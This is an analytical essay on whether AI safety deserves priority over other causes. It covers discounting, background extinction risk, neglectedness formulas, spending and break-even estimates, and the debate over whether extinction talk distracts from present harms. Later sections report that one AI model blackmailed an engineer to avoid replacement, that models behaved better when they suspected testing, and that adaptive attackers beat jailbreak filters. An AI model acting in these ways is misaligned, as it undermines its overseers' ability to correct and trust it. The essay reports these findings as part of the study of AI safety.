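Even a small discount rate greatly reduces how much future lives count. In the modest future, about 100 million people are born each year. At a discount rate of 1 percent a year, all those lives are worth 100 million ÷ 0.01, or 10 billion present lives, so counting the whole future only slightly more than doubles what is at stake. Greaves and MacAskill concede that their argument fails with even a modest rate of this kind.

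They reply that a person's date of birth is no reason to care less about them. At a discount rate of 1 percent a year, one death today would count for as much as about 21,000 deaths a thousand years from now, which is hard to defend if the victims suffer equally. Greaves and MacAskill say that nearly all moral philosophers reject pure time preference but that economists are more divided, with 38 percent of the discounting specialists in one survey of economists favouring a rate of zero. Some philosophers argue that it is acceptable to care more about our contemporaries, as it is for parents to care more about their own children, but Greaves and MacAskill doubt that this justifies a large enough discount to defeat their argument.

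There is a better reason to discount the future, which is that it may never happen. That is the basis of Thorstad's objection.

### Would survival be good?

Saving 100 trillion lives is good only if those lives are worth living. Bostrom calls the assumption that they would be "weak", meaning undemanding, because a civilisation able to settle other galaxies could also provide decent living conditions. But it might not choose to. Humanity is richer than ever and still raises billions of animals in factory farms, and future societies might treat conscious machines just as badly.

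Moderate doubt about whether the future will be good doesn't change the conclusion much. If there is a 60 percent chance that it will be good and a 40 percent chance that it will be equally bad, its expected value is 0.6 − 0.4, or a fifth of what it would be if it were certain to be good. A fifth of 100 trillion lives is still an enormous number. But if the chances are equal, the expected value of survival is zero, and anyone more pessimistic than that would conclude that extinction was better.

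Greaves and MacAskill answer that work on AI could still be worthwhile, because it can improve a future that will exist anyway. A pessimist can accept this argument and support research on preventing a permanent dictatorship. The argument gives the pessimist no reason to prevent extinction for the sake of future generations, but preventing it would still save the people alive now.

### If the danger never ends

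David Thorstad, who also doubts that AI systems will seek power, argues in *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2024) that the usual estimates of the value of preventing extinction contain a few errors, and that correcting them makes the value far lower. In an earlier version, *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2023), he accepts for the sake of argument that we should add up everyone's welfare, including that of future people.

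His objection about background risk starts from a simple fact. People who survive one danger still have to survive all the others. Suppose the risk of extinction is r in every century. The chance of surviving one century is 1 − r, the chance of surviving two is (1 − r)², and so on. Adding these chances gives the expected number of further centuries:

(1 − r) + (1 − r)² + (1 − r)³ + … = (1 − r) / r

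When r is small, this is about 1/r. A 1 percent risk means about 100 more centuries, while a 20 percent risk means only four.

If we removed all the risk from this century and left later centuries as they are, humanity would be certain to survive this century and could then expect another (1 − r)/r centuries, an expected gain of exactly one century. Removing half of this century's risk would gain half a century. Thorstad shows in *High risk, low reward*, using a model from Ord, that these gains are the same whether the risk is 20 percent or 0.1 percent. In the modest future, a century holds 10 billion lives, far fewer than 100 trillion.

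This changes the result of Greaves and MacAskill's AI example. The $1 billion still lowers this century's risk by one in 100,000, but it now protects only about 1/r centuries.

| Extinction risk in each later century | Centuries expected if we survive this one | Lives saved per $100 spent on AI safety | Compared with bed nets |
|---|---|---|---|
| None for a million years | 10,000 | 100 | 4,000 times |
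| 0.1% | 1,000 | 10 | 400 times |
| 1% | 100 | 1 | 40 times |
| 20% | 5 | 0.05 | 2 times |

A twofold advantage is much smaller than the uncertainty in the guesses behind it. So people who think humanity faces a high risk in every century have less reason to expect huge long-term benefits from reducing it now. Those benefits grow only somewhat if future centuries are better than ours. Suppose every century carried a 20 percent risk, and a century's value grew with the square of its number, so that the hundredth was worth 10,000 times as much as the first. Cutting this century's risk from 20 to 18 percent would still be worth less than five present centuries.

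Thorstad also recalculates a published estimate that spending $250 billion on preventing biological catastrophes would buy a year of life for between $18 and $50. With a 20 percent background risk, the cost rises to between $7,100 and $20,000. If the spending lowers the biological risk only in this century, instead of in every century, the cost becomes $35,000 to $100,000. He estimates that the best global health programmes buy a year of life for about $100.

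The number of future people matters too. In most rich countries, people have too few children to replace themselves, and the rest of the world is moving the same way. Thorstad cites a projection by Mike Geruso and Dean Spears that, if fertility settles at 1.66 births per woman, only 20 to 30 billion more people will ever be born. On Greaves and MacAskill's other assumptions, AI safety work would then save a life for about $2,600 to $3,600, which is roughly what it costs to save one with bed nets.

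These objections mostly concern facts, so longtermists can reply without changing their moral views. Nobody can know birth rates in the year 3000, and a 1 percent chance of the modest future adds a trillion expected lives to the demographers' 30 billion. Thorstad himself notes that populations of conscious machines might grow even if human populations don't. In *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* (2025), the blogger Bentham's Bulldog gives 10^52 as an example of how many people the future could hold. A one-in-a-trillion chance of reaching that number would add 10^40 expected lives, enough to decide the result of the calculation.

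### Could the danger fall?

Reducing today's risk is worth much more if later centuries will be safer, an assumption Thorstad calls the time of perils hypothesis. He compares someone with a 20 percent chance of dying on each day of a weekend to someone who faces the same chance every day for a year. The first person has a 64 percent chance of surviving to enjoy a long life, so extra protection is worth a lot. The second will almost certainly die whatever they do on the first day.

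Suppose the risk to humanity is 20 percent a century for two centuries and 0.1 percent a century afterwards. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth is then worth as much as 16 centuries like the present one. The same cut is worth 2.8 centuries if the dangerous period lasts ten centuries, and only 0.1 if it lasts fifty or never ends. The case therefore depends on the risk falling soon and to a very low level.

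Carl Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will become wise enough to handle its technology. Leopold Aschenbrenner argues that as people get richer, an extra purchase matters less to them and they have more to lose, so they should spend a growing share of their income on safety. Others expect settlements on other planets to protect humanity from any single disaster.

Thorstad doubts all three. Better institutions might help somewhat, but a government that represents a twentieth of the world's people would have at most twenty times as much reason to prevent extinction if it represented everyone. The risk has to fall by much more than a factor of twenty. Aschenbrenner's model treats consumption as the source of danger, but most of the feared risks come from new technology, and future societies will have more of it. Even safety technology can be dangerous, because a machine that can push an asteroid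 away from Earth could also push one towards it. Settlements on Mars would protect against asteroids and volcanoes, but Ord puts all natural risks together at only 1 in 10,000 a century, and an AI system that could take over Earth could probably reach Mars too.

AI itself is another reason to expect the risk to fall. Superintelligent systems that did what people wanted might prevent engineered plagues, nuclear war and the release of dangerous AI. Making AI safe would then protect later centuries too, unlike preventing a single plague or nuclear war. Thorstad mentions this possibility but leaves it aside as too large a question for his paper. It may be the longtermist's best argument for ranking AI above nuclear war, but it requires AI to be powerful enough to police the world and safe enough to be trusted to do so.

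The danger has not clearly fallen since 1945, because nuclear weapons still exist and engineered pathogens and AI now add to it.

Even a small chance that the danger will fall can matter. Suppose there is a 99 percent chance that the risk stays at 20 percent a century, and a 1 percent chance that it drops to almost nothing after this century. If humanity survives this century, its expected future is then 0.99 × 5 + 0.01 × 10,000, or about 105 centuries. On these assumptions, AI safety work is again about 40 times as effective as bed nets. Nearly all of that advantage comes from the 1 percent chance, so anyone who objects to letting small chances of enormous benefits decide the matter will not accept this argument.

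### How much weight future people need

If future people are given no weight, AI safety work in Greaves and MacAskill's example saves a life for about $12,200. American regulators value a life at $7 million or more, hundreds of times that amount, so the case for spending more public money on AI safety still holds. But the work is no more cost-effective than bed nets, and whether AI ranks above nuclear war depends on whose forecasts one trusts.

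If future people count a little, the result depends on how we discount them. If each of the 100 trillion future people counts a thousandth as much as a living person, the future is worth 100 billion present lives. AI safety work then saves the equivalent of one present life for about $920, which is less than bed nets cost per life saved. Discounting by 1 percent a year instead raises the cost to about $5,500, slightly more than bed nets. If the risk stays at 20 percent a century, counting future people a thousandth as much as living people adds less than 1 percent to what is at stake.

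If future people count fully and the risk of existential catastrophe is likely to fall, preventing such a catastrophe matters far more than solving any problem humanity can recover from, including nearly everything relief workers and planners faced in 1945. AI safety is then the most important problem if AI is the most likely cause of such a catastrophe and work on it is at least as effective as work on the other causes. If the risk is certain to stay high, AI safety is only about twice as effective as bed nets, even when future people count fully.

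## What one more dollar or worker can achieve

Even if AI is the most likely cause of an existential catastrophe, AI safety could be a poor use of the next dollar. That would be the case if nobody knew how to reduce the risk, or if others had already paid for everything that would reduce it. Anyone choosing a charity or a career therefore has to estimate what their own contribution would change, given what everyone else is doing.

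### The formula

The usual method splits that estimate into scale, tractability and neglectedness. Coefficient Giving, a grant-maker formerly called Open Philanthropy, created it, and 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* turns it into a formula. Each factor is a ratio, as the essay *Against neglectedness* sets out:

- scale = good done ÷ percentage of the problem solved
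- tractability = percentage of the problem solved ÷ percentage increase in resources
- neglectedness = percentage increase in resources ÷ extra dollar

When we multiply the three ratios, the percentage of the problem solved and the percentage increase in resources cancel out, leaving the good done per extra dollar. The same formula works for an extra worker.

Suppose a disease will kill a million people, the world spends $100 million fighting it, and doubling that budget would save a tenth of the victims. Each 1 percent increase in spending then saves about 0.1 percent of the victims, or 1,000 people. An extra $1 million is a 1 percent increase, so it saves about 1,000 lives, at $1,000 each. If the world already spent $10 billion and everything else were the same, the extra $1 million would be an increase of only 0.01 percent and would save about 10 lives, at $100,000 each.

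### Why extra money usually buys less

The example assumes that doubling the budget saves a tenth of the victims whether the budget starts at $100 million or $10 billion. Economists call these logarithmic returns. If the good done is k × ln(R), where R is the resources already spent and k is a constant, the next dollar achieves k/R, which halves every time R doubles.

Cotton-Barratt's *Areas of endeavour* gives a reason to expect diminishing returns in research. A field might have thirty equally valuable problems, of which ten cost about $1 million each to solve, ten cost $10 million each and ten cost $100 million each. Researchers who start with the cheapest would solve the first ten for about $10 million. Solving the next ten would bring the same benefit for $100 million, and the last ten for $1 billion.

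Returns are still roughly logarithmic even if researchers can't tell which problems are easy. Cotton-Barratt modelled 200 problems, each 5 percent harder than the one before, with everyone working on all of them at once. Doubling total effort from 1,000 to 2,000 units divided the value of the next unit by 1.9, compared with 2 for exactly logarithmic returns. With only 100 problems, the figure was 1.4, because the researchers were running out of problems and could concentrate on those left.

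He warns that the approximation can be inaccurate near the beginning or end of a field, and AI safety is still young. He also assumes that no single discovery is worth far more than the rest. If making AI safe depends instead on one breakthrough, and we have no idea how much effort it needs, it may be about as likely to take between $1 billion and $2 billion as between $2 billion and $4 billion. Each doubling of spending then adds about the same chance of success.

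Logarithmic returns also limit how much tractability can vary. According to the online post *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)*, a typical problem might have a 10 percent chance of being solved if resources double. A problem ten times as tractable would almost certainly be solved by one doubling, and such problems are rare. A problem a tenth as tractable would need about ten doublings, or a thousand times the resources, for the same 10 percent chance. Most solvable problems are probably more tractable than that. So if AI has 300 times the scale of another problem and is equally neglected, someone who ranks the other problem first has to claim that it is more than 300 times as tractable, or reject the assumption of logarithmic returns.

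### Where the formula fails

Some people have good reason to reject it. When Covid-19 appeared, nobody had yet spent anything on a vaccine. A commenter on the tractability post points out that raising the budget from $1 million to $2 million could not have supplied billions of people, but raising it from $100 billion to $200 billion could have made a real difference. The Global Priorities Project gives a similar example of a job that combines a task of unknown difficulty with routine work that takes 1,000 units of effort, so nobody can finish it with fewer than 1,000. Small early contributions are useful only if other people eventually provide the rest.

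For other problems, returns don't diminish for a long time. Hauling rubbish out of a yard costs about the same per truckload until the yard is empty, so we can infer little about what the next dollar will achieve from how much someone has already spent.

A third kind of problem has no plan of attack. The mathematician Richard Hamming said that physicists at Bell Labs didn't work on teleportation, however valuable it would be, because they had no way to begin. Some people think the same is true of AI safety. A commenter quotes Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest AI safety organisations, as saying that its staff saw no promising "angle of attack on the core problem". Two of the institute's leading figures, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, now argue that people should stop building generally capable AI. If they are right, an extra dollar may achieve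 more in a political campaign than in a laboratory.

The three factors also affect one another. A problem may be neglected because others have tried to solve it and given up, or because there is nobody to pay. One commenter who looked into helping people adapt to extreme heat could not find any organisation to fund. The formula would give such a field a high score for neglectedness, although a donor could achieve almost nothing there in the short run.

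The result also depends on how broadly we define a problem. "Combating malaria" will usually score better than "global health", because malaria is one of the best parts of global health to work on. People can make a worse mistake with AI by counting every danger it might pose when they judge scale, but only specialised alignment researchers when they judge neglectedness. 80,000 Hours warns that both judgements must use the same definition.

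They must also decide whether to count effort that helps by accident. Biomedical researchers have probably done more to slow ageing than the few people who study ageing directly. Engineers who make AI products more reliable to please customers may also reduce the risk of a catastrophe. 80,000 Hours counts only direct effort, and lowers its estimate of a problem's tractability if most of the progress comes from indirect effort.

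With so many judgments to make, people can easily get the answer they wanted. *ITN 201 pitfalls in ITN BOTECs*, a 2025 guide to such calculations, calls this "conclusion-laundering". An author enters their opinions into the formula as numbers, and the result looks like a finding although it restates those opinions.

### People and money

80,000 Hours' *How we rank the world’s most pressing problems (and why)* cites a September 2025 count of about 600 full-time technical AI safety researchers and 500 non-technical ones. The organisation's other estimate, of a "few thousand" people, covers work on a wider set of risks. Only tens of people focus on preventing someone from using AI to seize power, while millions work on climate change or global health.

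The spending figures below are rough, and they don't all measure the same thing.

| Problem | Spending a year | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| AI alignment and control | up to $1 billion | government and grant funding |
| Worst-case pandemics | up to $10 billion | all work likely to help |
| Climate change | about $100 billion | government and grant funding |
| Global health | about $300 billion | all spending, from an older estimate |
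| Nuclear security | over $2 billion | American government non-proliferation work only |

Philanthropists gave $6 billion to $10 billion to address climate change in 2024. Total climate finance, which includes private investment in things like solar farms, is about $1.6 trillion. Private donors give far less to nuclear security than to climate change, probably tens of millions of dollars a year, and the MacArthur Foundation, long one of the largest donors, has left the field. A donor who thinks nuclear war is almost as dangerous as AI could therefore reasonably choose to fund nuclear security.

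AI companies' spending on safety is harder to determine. They employ many of the best-known safety researchers, but salaries don't include the computing power those researchers use, which can cost more than their pay. In 2023, OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had then secured to a new team working on the control of superintelligence, but it dissolved the team less than a year later. Counts of grants and researchers also leave out the cost of delays, such as when OpenAI halted training for two weeks in August 2026 for safety reasons.

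Governments spend much less on AI safety than companies spend on making AI more powerful. Britain set up what is now its AI Security Institute with £100 million in 2023, while companies invest hundreds of billions of dollars in AI development each year.

AI safety was therefore still neglected in late 2026 compared with climate change, global health or AI development itself, though much less than it had been. Shulman and Thornley put annual spending at under $100 million, based on an estimate for 2020. If the comparable figure is now near $1 billion and returns are logarithmic, an extra dollar achieves about a tenth of what it did then. The true fall may be smaller, because the two estimates cover different work and because researchers can now study powerful systems that they could mostly only speculate about in 2015.

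AI safety looks more neglected when measured by its workers than by its funding. It has roughly 1,000 full-time workers and $1 billion a year in funding. On 80,000 Hours' scoring scale, a field with that many workers is ten times as neglected as a field with that much funding. The organisation recommends using whichever measure makes a field look less neglected.

### A break-even calculation

If $1 billion of AI safety work lowered the chance of human extinction by 0.01 percentage points, or one in 10,000, it would save an average of 820,000 of the world's 8.2 billion people, at about $1,220 per life.

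80,000 Hours cites the charity evaluator GiveWell for the claim that some health charities can save a child's life for about $3,000. On these figures, AI safety work saves about two and a half times as many lives for the same money, not counting future generations.

At $3,000 a life, $1 billion given to health charities saves about 333,000 people. To match that, the same amount spent on AI safety would have to lower the risk by 0.0041 percentage points, or about 1 in 25,000. If saving a life costs $5,000, the required cut falls to 0.0024 points. It would be smaller still if health charities couldn't find a billion dollars' worth of opportunities at today's prices, which is possible. But they mostly save young children, who may gain 60 years of life, while the average person alive has about 40 years left, so counting years of life instead of lives raises the required cut by about half.

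The result depends on the 0.01 points, which is an assumption that nobody has measured. With Greaves and MacAskill's guess, which is ten times lower, a dollar given to AI safety does a quarter as much good as a dollar given to the health charities.

80,000 Hours thinks 10,000 determined people could plausibly lower AI risk by 1 percent, which would save 80 million lives, or 8,000 for each of them. It estimates that this is perhaps 20 times as many lives as one person could save by donating to global health over a career.

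But 80 million is 1 percent of everyone alive, so "1 percent" here must mean a full percentage point. If the risk is 5 percent and those 10,000 people reduce it by a hundredth of its size, it falls by only 0.05 percentage points and they save 400 lives each. The global health donor also saves 400, so the twentyfold advantage disappears.

The more money AI safety receives, the more it must achieve to justify the spending. If donors doubled the field's budget for ten years, the extra money would have to save one life per $3,000 to match health charities that save lives at that rate.

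| Current annual budget | Extra cost over ten years | Cut needed to break even | As a share of a 3% risk | As a share of a 0.38% risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million | $1 billion | 0.0041 points | 0.14% | 1.1% |
| $1 billion | $10 billion | 0.041 points | 1.4% | 11% |
| $10 billion | $100 billion | 0.41 points | 14% | more than all of it |

In the 2022 tournament, AI specialists put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3 percent, and superforecasters put it at 0.38 percent. The field spends about $1 billion a year. For AI safety to be a better use of a donor's money than the health charities, doubling that spending would have to remove only a seventieth of the risk if the specialists are right, but a ninth if the superforecasters are right, which is a lot to expect without a tested method. If the field spent $10 billion a year, a donor who trusts the superforecasters should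 choose the health charities even if doubling the spending would eliminate the risk.

These thresholds apply to a donor who could buy bed nets instead. They would be lower for a government that values its citizens' lives at millions of dollars each, or for anyone who counts future generations.

### Does safety work reduce the risk?

Researchers can compare villages that received bed nets with villages that didn't. AI safety researchers have no past AI catastrophes to count, so they usually measure how often a system misbehaves in a test instead.

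By that measure, some methods work well. In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, trained two models to reason, before acting, about a set of rules against deceiving people. In tests, the rate of covert misbehaviour fell from 13 to 0.4 percent in one model and from 8.7 to 0.3 percent in the other. But the models also became more likely to remark that they were probably being tested, and they behaved better when they thought so, so some of the improvement may disappear outside tests.

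Defences against AI misuse have a similar weakness, in that they can stop nearly all earlier attacks and still fail against someone who has studied them. In early 2025, Anthropic reported that filters on a model's inputs and outputs had cut the success rate of attempts to extract forbidden information from 86 percent to 4.4 percent. That October, other researchers tested a range of defences against attackers who could adapt to them. According to 80,000 Hours' summary, human attackers eventually succeeded every time, and automated attacks usually succeeded in 90 percent of cases.

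Safety training can also fail in situations that engineers didn't foresee. In an Anthropic test, Claude Opus 4 read emails implying that it would soon be replaced and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. According to 80,000 Hours, it blackmailed him in about 90 percent of runs, although Anthropic had trained it at length not to harm people. It first wrote that this was "risky and unethical". Researchers still disagree about whether it was trying to preserve itself. Either way, its training had evidently taught it to recognise bad behaviour but didn't reliably prevent it. The Hugging Face attack also suggests this weakness.

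Fixing such failures may do little to lower the chance of a catastrophe. Suppose a training method removes 97 percent of the deception that tests can detect, and a tenth of the total risk comes from such deception. The method then lowers the total risk by at most 9.7 percent. If most of the danger comes from systems that recognise a test and behave well until it is over, the method might not lower the risk at all.

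A donor also has to account for what would have happened anyway. Companies have commercial reasons to fix a model that insults customers or deletes their files, so outside money probably achieves more on dangers that customers won't complain about.

The work is still useful, because engineers can't correct a problem they haven't found, and someone found each failure above by testing for it. People who fund safety research are betting that many small improvements will add up, and that today's systems, if trustworthy enough, can help make the next ones safe. That bet is reasonable if cutting the risk by a seventieth is enough to break even, but the test results don't show whether the work cuts the risk by more or less than that.

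### Could safety work make things worse?

An extra dollar or worker could even do harm. A commenter on the tractability post reports that Luke Muehlhauser, a specialist in AI policy, thinks almost all the AI governance proposals he examines are as likely to do harm as good. Concern about safety helped inspire the founding of OpenAI in 2015 and Anthropic in 2021, and both are now in the race that worries safety researchers. Some of those researchers also helped develop training on human ratings, which later turned language models into popular products.

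In *AI Safety*, Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne turn this worry into a general argument. They imagine watching a climber who is certain to fall. Four feet up, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk will help her climb higher but won't stop her from eventually falling, so giving it to her turns a broken ankle into a death.

The argument about AI has four premises.

1. A serious AI failure will happen at some point. The three philosophers define this as an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.
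2. The more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse we should expect the result to be.
3. Safety measures postpone the first failure until AI is more powerful.
4. We shouldn't do something if we expect it to make things worse.

Together, these steps imply that we should not make AI safer. Cappelen and colleagues present this as a puzzle in which each step looks sound but the conclusion is hard to believe. They don't extend the argument to sterilising surgical instruments, because sterilising the instruments doesn't make them more dangerous.

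Cappelen and colleagues doubt that the failure can be avoided by improving safety faster than AI becomes dangerous, because every safeguard depends on fallible people, such as programmers and regulators. They also think safety gets harder to improve as it nears perfection, just as a smaller bullseye is harder to hit, while doing damage takes no precision. If safety and danger stayed evenly matched, a brief lapse would eventually allow a disaster, and the later it came, the worse it would be.

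These are reasons to expect some failure, but the argument also depends on an early failure preventing a later one. The climber stops climbing when she breaks her ankle, but an AI company might apologise and carry on after an accident. Preventing that accident would then simply save its victims. The philosophers discuss a similar case, in which a terrorist plans to destroy a village, then a town, then a city, and we can save only the village. Saving it means that the first successful attack is the larger one on the town, but it is still clearly right to save the village. They answer that AI is less predictable, since a small disaster might prompt precautions that prevent a large one.

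How likely would that have to be? Suppose a safety measure would prevent an AI accident that would otherwise kill a million people, and would also lower the later risk of human extinction from 10 to 9 percent. Without the measure, the accident would happen, but it might lead governments to stop dangerous AI permanently, which would remove the 10 percent risk.

If there is a 5 percent chance that the accident would have made governments stop, the risk of extinction without the measure is 9.5 percent, so the measure is worth having. If that chance is 30 percent, the risk without the measure is 7 percent, and the measure causes far more deaths than it prevents.

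After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI resumed training within weeks, which suggests that minor accidents don't stop development for long. That attack killed nobody, however, and a deadly accident could have a much larger effect, just as the Chernobyl disaster in 1986 led Italy to close all its nuclear power stations. But relying on such an accident to stop AI development would mean leaving people in danger in the hope that their deaths would make others more careful.

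The argument is more useful for choosing between kinds of safety work. It counts most against work that resembles the chalk, such as making a system just reliable enough for a company to give it more power. It counts little against restricting computer hardware or banning certain research, which are like keeping the climber near the ground. Cappelen and colleagues mention both as possible policies. They also accept that fixing handles to the rock could be good, because handles help the climber slow her fall as well as climb. A reliable way to shut down a data centre might do the same for AI.

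### The extra dollar after 1945

By the end of 1951, the United States had given at least $25 billion in post-war aid, so another $1 million would have increased the total by 0.004 percent. If returns were logarithmic, a dollar added then would have achieved about 1/250 as much as a dollar added when the total was $100 million. The aid as a whole could still have been worth far more than it cost.

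In 1946, another shipload of wheat fed about as many people as the one before it, because millions were still hungry. An American who posted a food parcel to Germany could do a lot of good even though governments were spending billions. The value of extra food fell sharply only once harvests recovered and people had enough to eat. By the early 1950s the dollar shortage was easing too, and another dollar of general aid would have achieved much less than five years earlier.

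Even then, one more person who knew how to spend the money well could have been valuable. For example, better rules for the Marshall Plan's dollar loans to Italian firms might have achieved more than a larger budget.

Control of the atomic bomb was far more neglected than reconstruction. A board of just five consultants, including Robert Oppenheimer, drafted most of the American plan for international control in early 1946. Their work would have scored extremely high on scale in the formula and close to the maximum on neglectedness, and a sixth consultant could have made a real difference to the text. But the plan also needed Stalin's consent, which a better text would probably not have won.

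## Whether attention to AI comes at the expense of other problems

When five consultants drafted the American plan for controlling the atomic bomb, their work did not reduce anyone's food supply, but sending grain to Germany left less for Britain. In July 1946 Britain began to ration bread, which it had not done even during the war, partly because its zone of Germany needed the grain. Ministers had to choose between bread for Britain and bread for Germany, but they could work on the bomb and the bread supply at the same time.

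Ranking AI against other problems matters only where they compete for the same limited resources. These might include money, skilled people, politicians' time or public attention, and competition is much stronger for some of these than for others.

### What the problems compete for

Worldwide, AI safety takes very little money from other problems. Even if all of its government and grant funding had come out of global health, global health would have lost only about a third of 1 percent of its funding. But the two do compete within a foundation that funds both, such as Coefficient Giving, where a larger budget for one usually means a smaller budget for the other.

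Skilled people are harder to share between problems. Most of the thousand or so full-time AI safety researchers could instead be building AI products or studying the harm those products already do, though few would otherwise be working on malaria. The shortage of skilled people is probably worst inside governments, which employ few people who can test an advanced AI model.

Politicians' time is limited too. A minister who spends a week on superintelligence can't spend that week on flood defences. A legislature may also pass only one major law on AI in a decade, so it matters a lot which dangers that law covers.

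Critics of extinction talk mention public attention most, but it is the least clearly fixed in supply of the four. Front-page space in a newspaper is limited, but a reader alarmed by one story about AI may read the next one more carefully.

### The distraction objection

This complaint predates ChatGPT. In 2016 Kate Crawford and Ryan Calo wrote in *Nature* that fears about AI's future were distracting researchers from the risks of systems already in use. The journal's editors made the same argument in June 2023, a few weeks after the Center for AI Safety published its statement on extinction. *Big bang, low bar*, an essay about the editorial, quotes them as writing, "Fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive."

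The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna were blunter that year in *Scientific American*. They pointed to wrongful arrests, surveillance and fake pornography, and accused AI companies of drawing regulators' attention to imaginary scenarios. In a statement with the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and two others, Bender had also said the real dangers were the exploitation of workers and the growing power of a few companies.

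Their strongest argument is about incentives. Talk of extinction makes a product sound immensely powerful, which may attract investors. It also makes the product's developers look like the only people who understand the danger, so governments invite them to help write the rules. Accepting rules about a hypothetical future system costs companies little, whereas rules about software used in hiring, or about the pay of the people who label their data, would cost them money now.

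People being harmed today also tend to have less influence than those worried about future harm. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* accuses wealthy countries of "minimizing future suffering while remaining ignorant of actual suffering", and cites Kenya as a place where misinformation was already a serious problem before language models. It also cites a British House of Lords warning that exaggerated fears of an apocalypse must not distract policymakers from cyber attacks, child abuse material and disinformation. The Lords added that a catastrophe was less likely but that nobody could rule it out.

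*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) checks whether each step in the argument holds. Investment in AI and talk of extinction rose together, but the simpler explanation is that ChatGPT caused both, by attracting money and then frightening people with the pace of development. Even if the talk brought in investors, that wouldn't mean anyone did less about present harms. Companies have their own reasons to worry about these harms, since a scandal over a biased product damages the brand.

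The critics have better evidence from Britain. In February 2025 the government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. One of the few public bodies able to test advanced models therefore gave up part of the critics' agenda. But the government was shifting its focus to crime and national security, not to the risk of extinction.

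The usual reply is that the same rules can serve both causes. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 covers both hiring software, where the main worry is discrimination, and the most powerful general models, where the worries include loss of control. Requiring developers to test their models, report serious incidents and protect employees who speak up is useful whether a model discriminates against black applicants or helps somebody design a virus.

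This reply holds for testing and reporting, but not for every policy. Limits on computing power don't help a rejected job applicant. An expensive licensing system might keep out reckless developers but leave the market to the few companies that can afford a licence, which would concentrate corporate power further. A legislator who worries about both reckless development and corporate power would then have to choose which to address.

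### What extinction headlines do to readers

Researchers can at least test whether frightening stories about AI make people worry less about other problems. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments with 10,800 people. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. The second had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third had 4,800 Americans.

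Participants in three groups each saw five headlines with their opening lines. One group's headlines were all about AI as a threat to humanity, another's were about harms such as bias and misinformation, and the third's were about AI's benefits. A control group saw no headlines. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in tone would not affect the groups' reactions. Depending on the study, participants then rated how capable AI was of causing each kind of outcome, how likely the outcome was within ten years, and how much it would matter.

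The extinction headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not lower ratings of its capability to cause immediate harms, which rose by 0.18 points in the first study and by a smaller amount in the third, though that smaller rise could have been chance. People thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than a catastrophe, whichever headlines they had read.

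One result was in the direction the critics expected. In the second study, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, though this fell just short of statistical significance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of hypotheses they tested. The larger third study found a rise of 0.11 points, with a margin of error of about 0.3 points either way. A drop as large as the second study's therefore looks unlikely, though a small one remains possible.

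This is good evidence that a handful of alarming headlines doesn't make people care less about AI's present harms. But someone filling in a rating scale can give extinction, bias and misinformation the highest score all at once, while a committee with limited time for hearings has to choose among them. The participants also answered just after reading, so the experiments can't show what years of such coverage would do. The published results cover only AI's own risks, so they don't show whether the headlines drew concern away from poverty or climate change.

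*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly treats the experiments as evidence against the simple idea that individuals get distracted, but considers the questions about funding, expertise and regulators' attention still open. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can make documented harms less visible. Testing that would require tracking hearings, grants and regulators' staff over several years and working out what would have happened without the talk of extinction.

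### How the public ranks AI

A pollster can make AI look like nearly everybody's priority or nearly nobody's, depending on whether people have to choose.

Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed the audience at a Harvard talk in March 2026, where Nate Soares spoke about his book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They asked whether people agreed with the Center for AI Safety's statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority alongside" other dangers. Of the 89 people who answered both before and after the talk, 93 percent agreed beforehand and 96 percent afterwards.

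Kestin and Soares acknowledge that people who go to a talk with that title on a weekday evening are not typical. In a 2023 poll, 70 percent of American voters agreed with the same statement, as did about 40 percent of Harvard undergraduates in 2024. None of these figures shows where people would rank AI, because the word "alongside" doesn't specify a ranking.

Pollsters asked harder questions before the American elections of November 2026. The Associated Press's *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* reports a poll on what the government should try to achieve with AI. In Pew Research Center's *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (2026), registered voters rated 16 issues one at a time. The National Herald's *US midterm voters want Congress to tackle costs, Iran war* reports what voters wanted the next Congress to put first. Gallup (2026) telephoned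 1,200 adults in July and asked them to name the most important problem facing the country, without giving them a list.

| Source | What people did | Result for AI | Highest result for anything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kestin and Soares | Agreed or disagreed with one statement | 93% agreed before the talk | No alternative offered |
| Associated Press | Rated goals for AI policy | About 80% rated human control highly important | Protecting workers, about 80% |
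| Pew Research Center | Rated 16 election issues | 44% called AI very important | The economy, 84% |
| National Herald | Rated priorities for Congress | About 40% for new AI laws | Living costs, about 80% |
| Gallup | Named the top problem unprompted | Under 0.5% named technology | Government and poor leadership, 28% |

Technology never rose above 1 percent in Gallup's monthly results between January and July. In PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026), published on election day, about 4 in 10 voters called the economy the most important issue and about 3 in 10 named the state of democracy, which left around 3 in 10 for everything else. People in a Gallup survey of 107 countries also named economic worries more often than any other national problem, according to Semafor's *Economic worries top list of world's concerns, report finds* (2026).

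An open-ended survey question could undercount worry about AI, because a person who expects to lose her job to it might answer "unemployment". The undercount must be small, since only 1 percent gave that answer in July. Yet *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026) reports that 27 percent of workers worry that technology could make their jobs obsolete, up seven percentage points from a year earlier. Evidently many people can share a worry that almost none of them would call their greatest.

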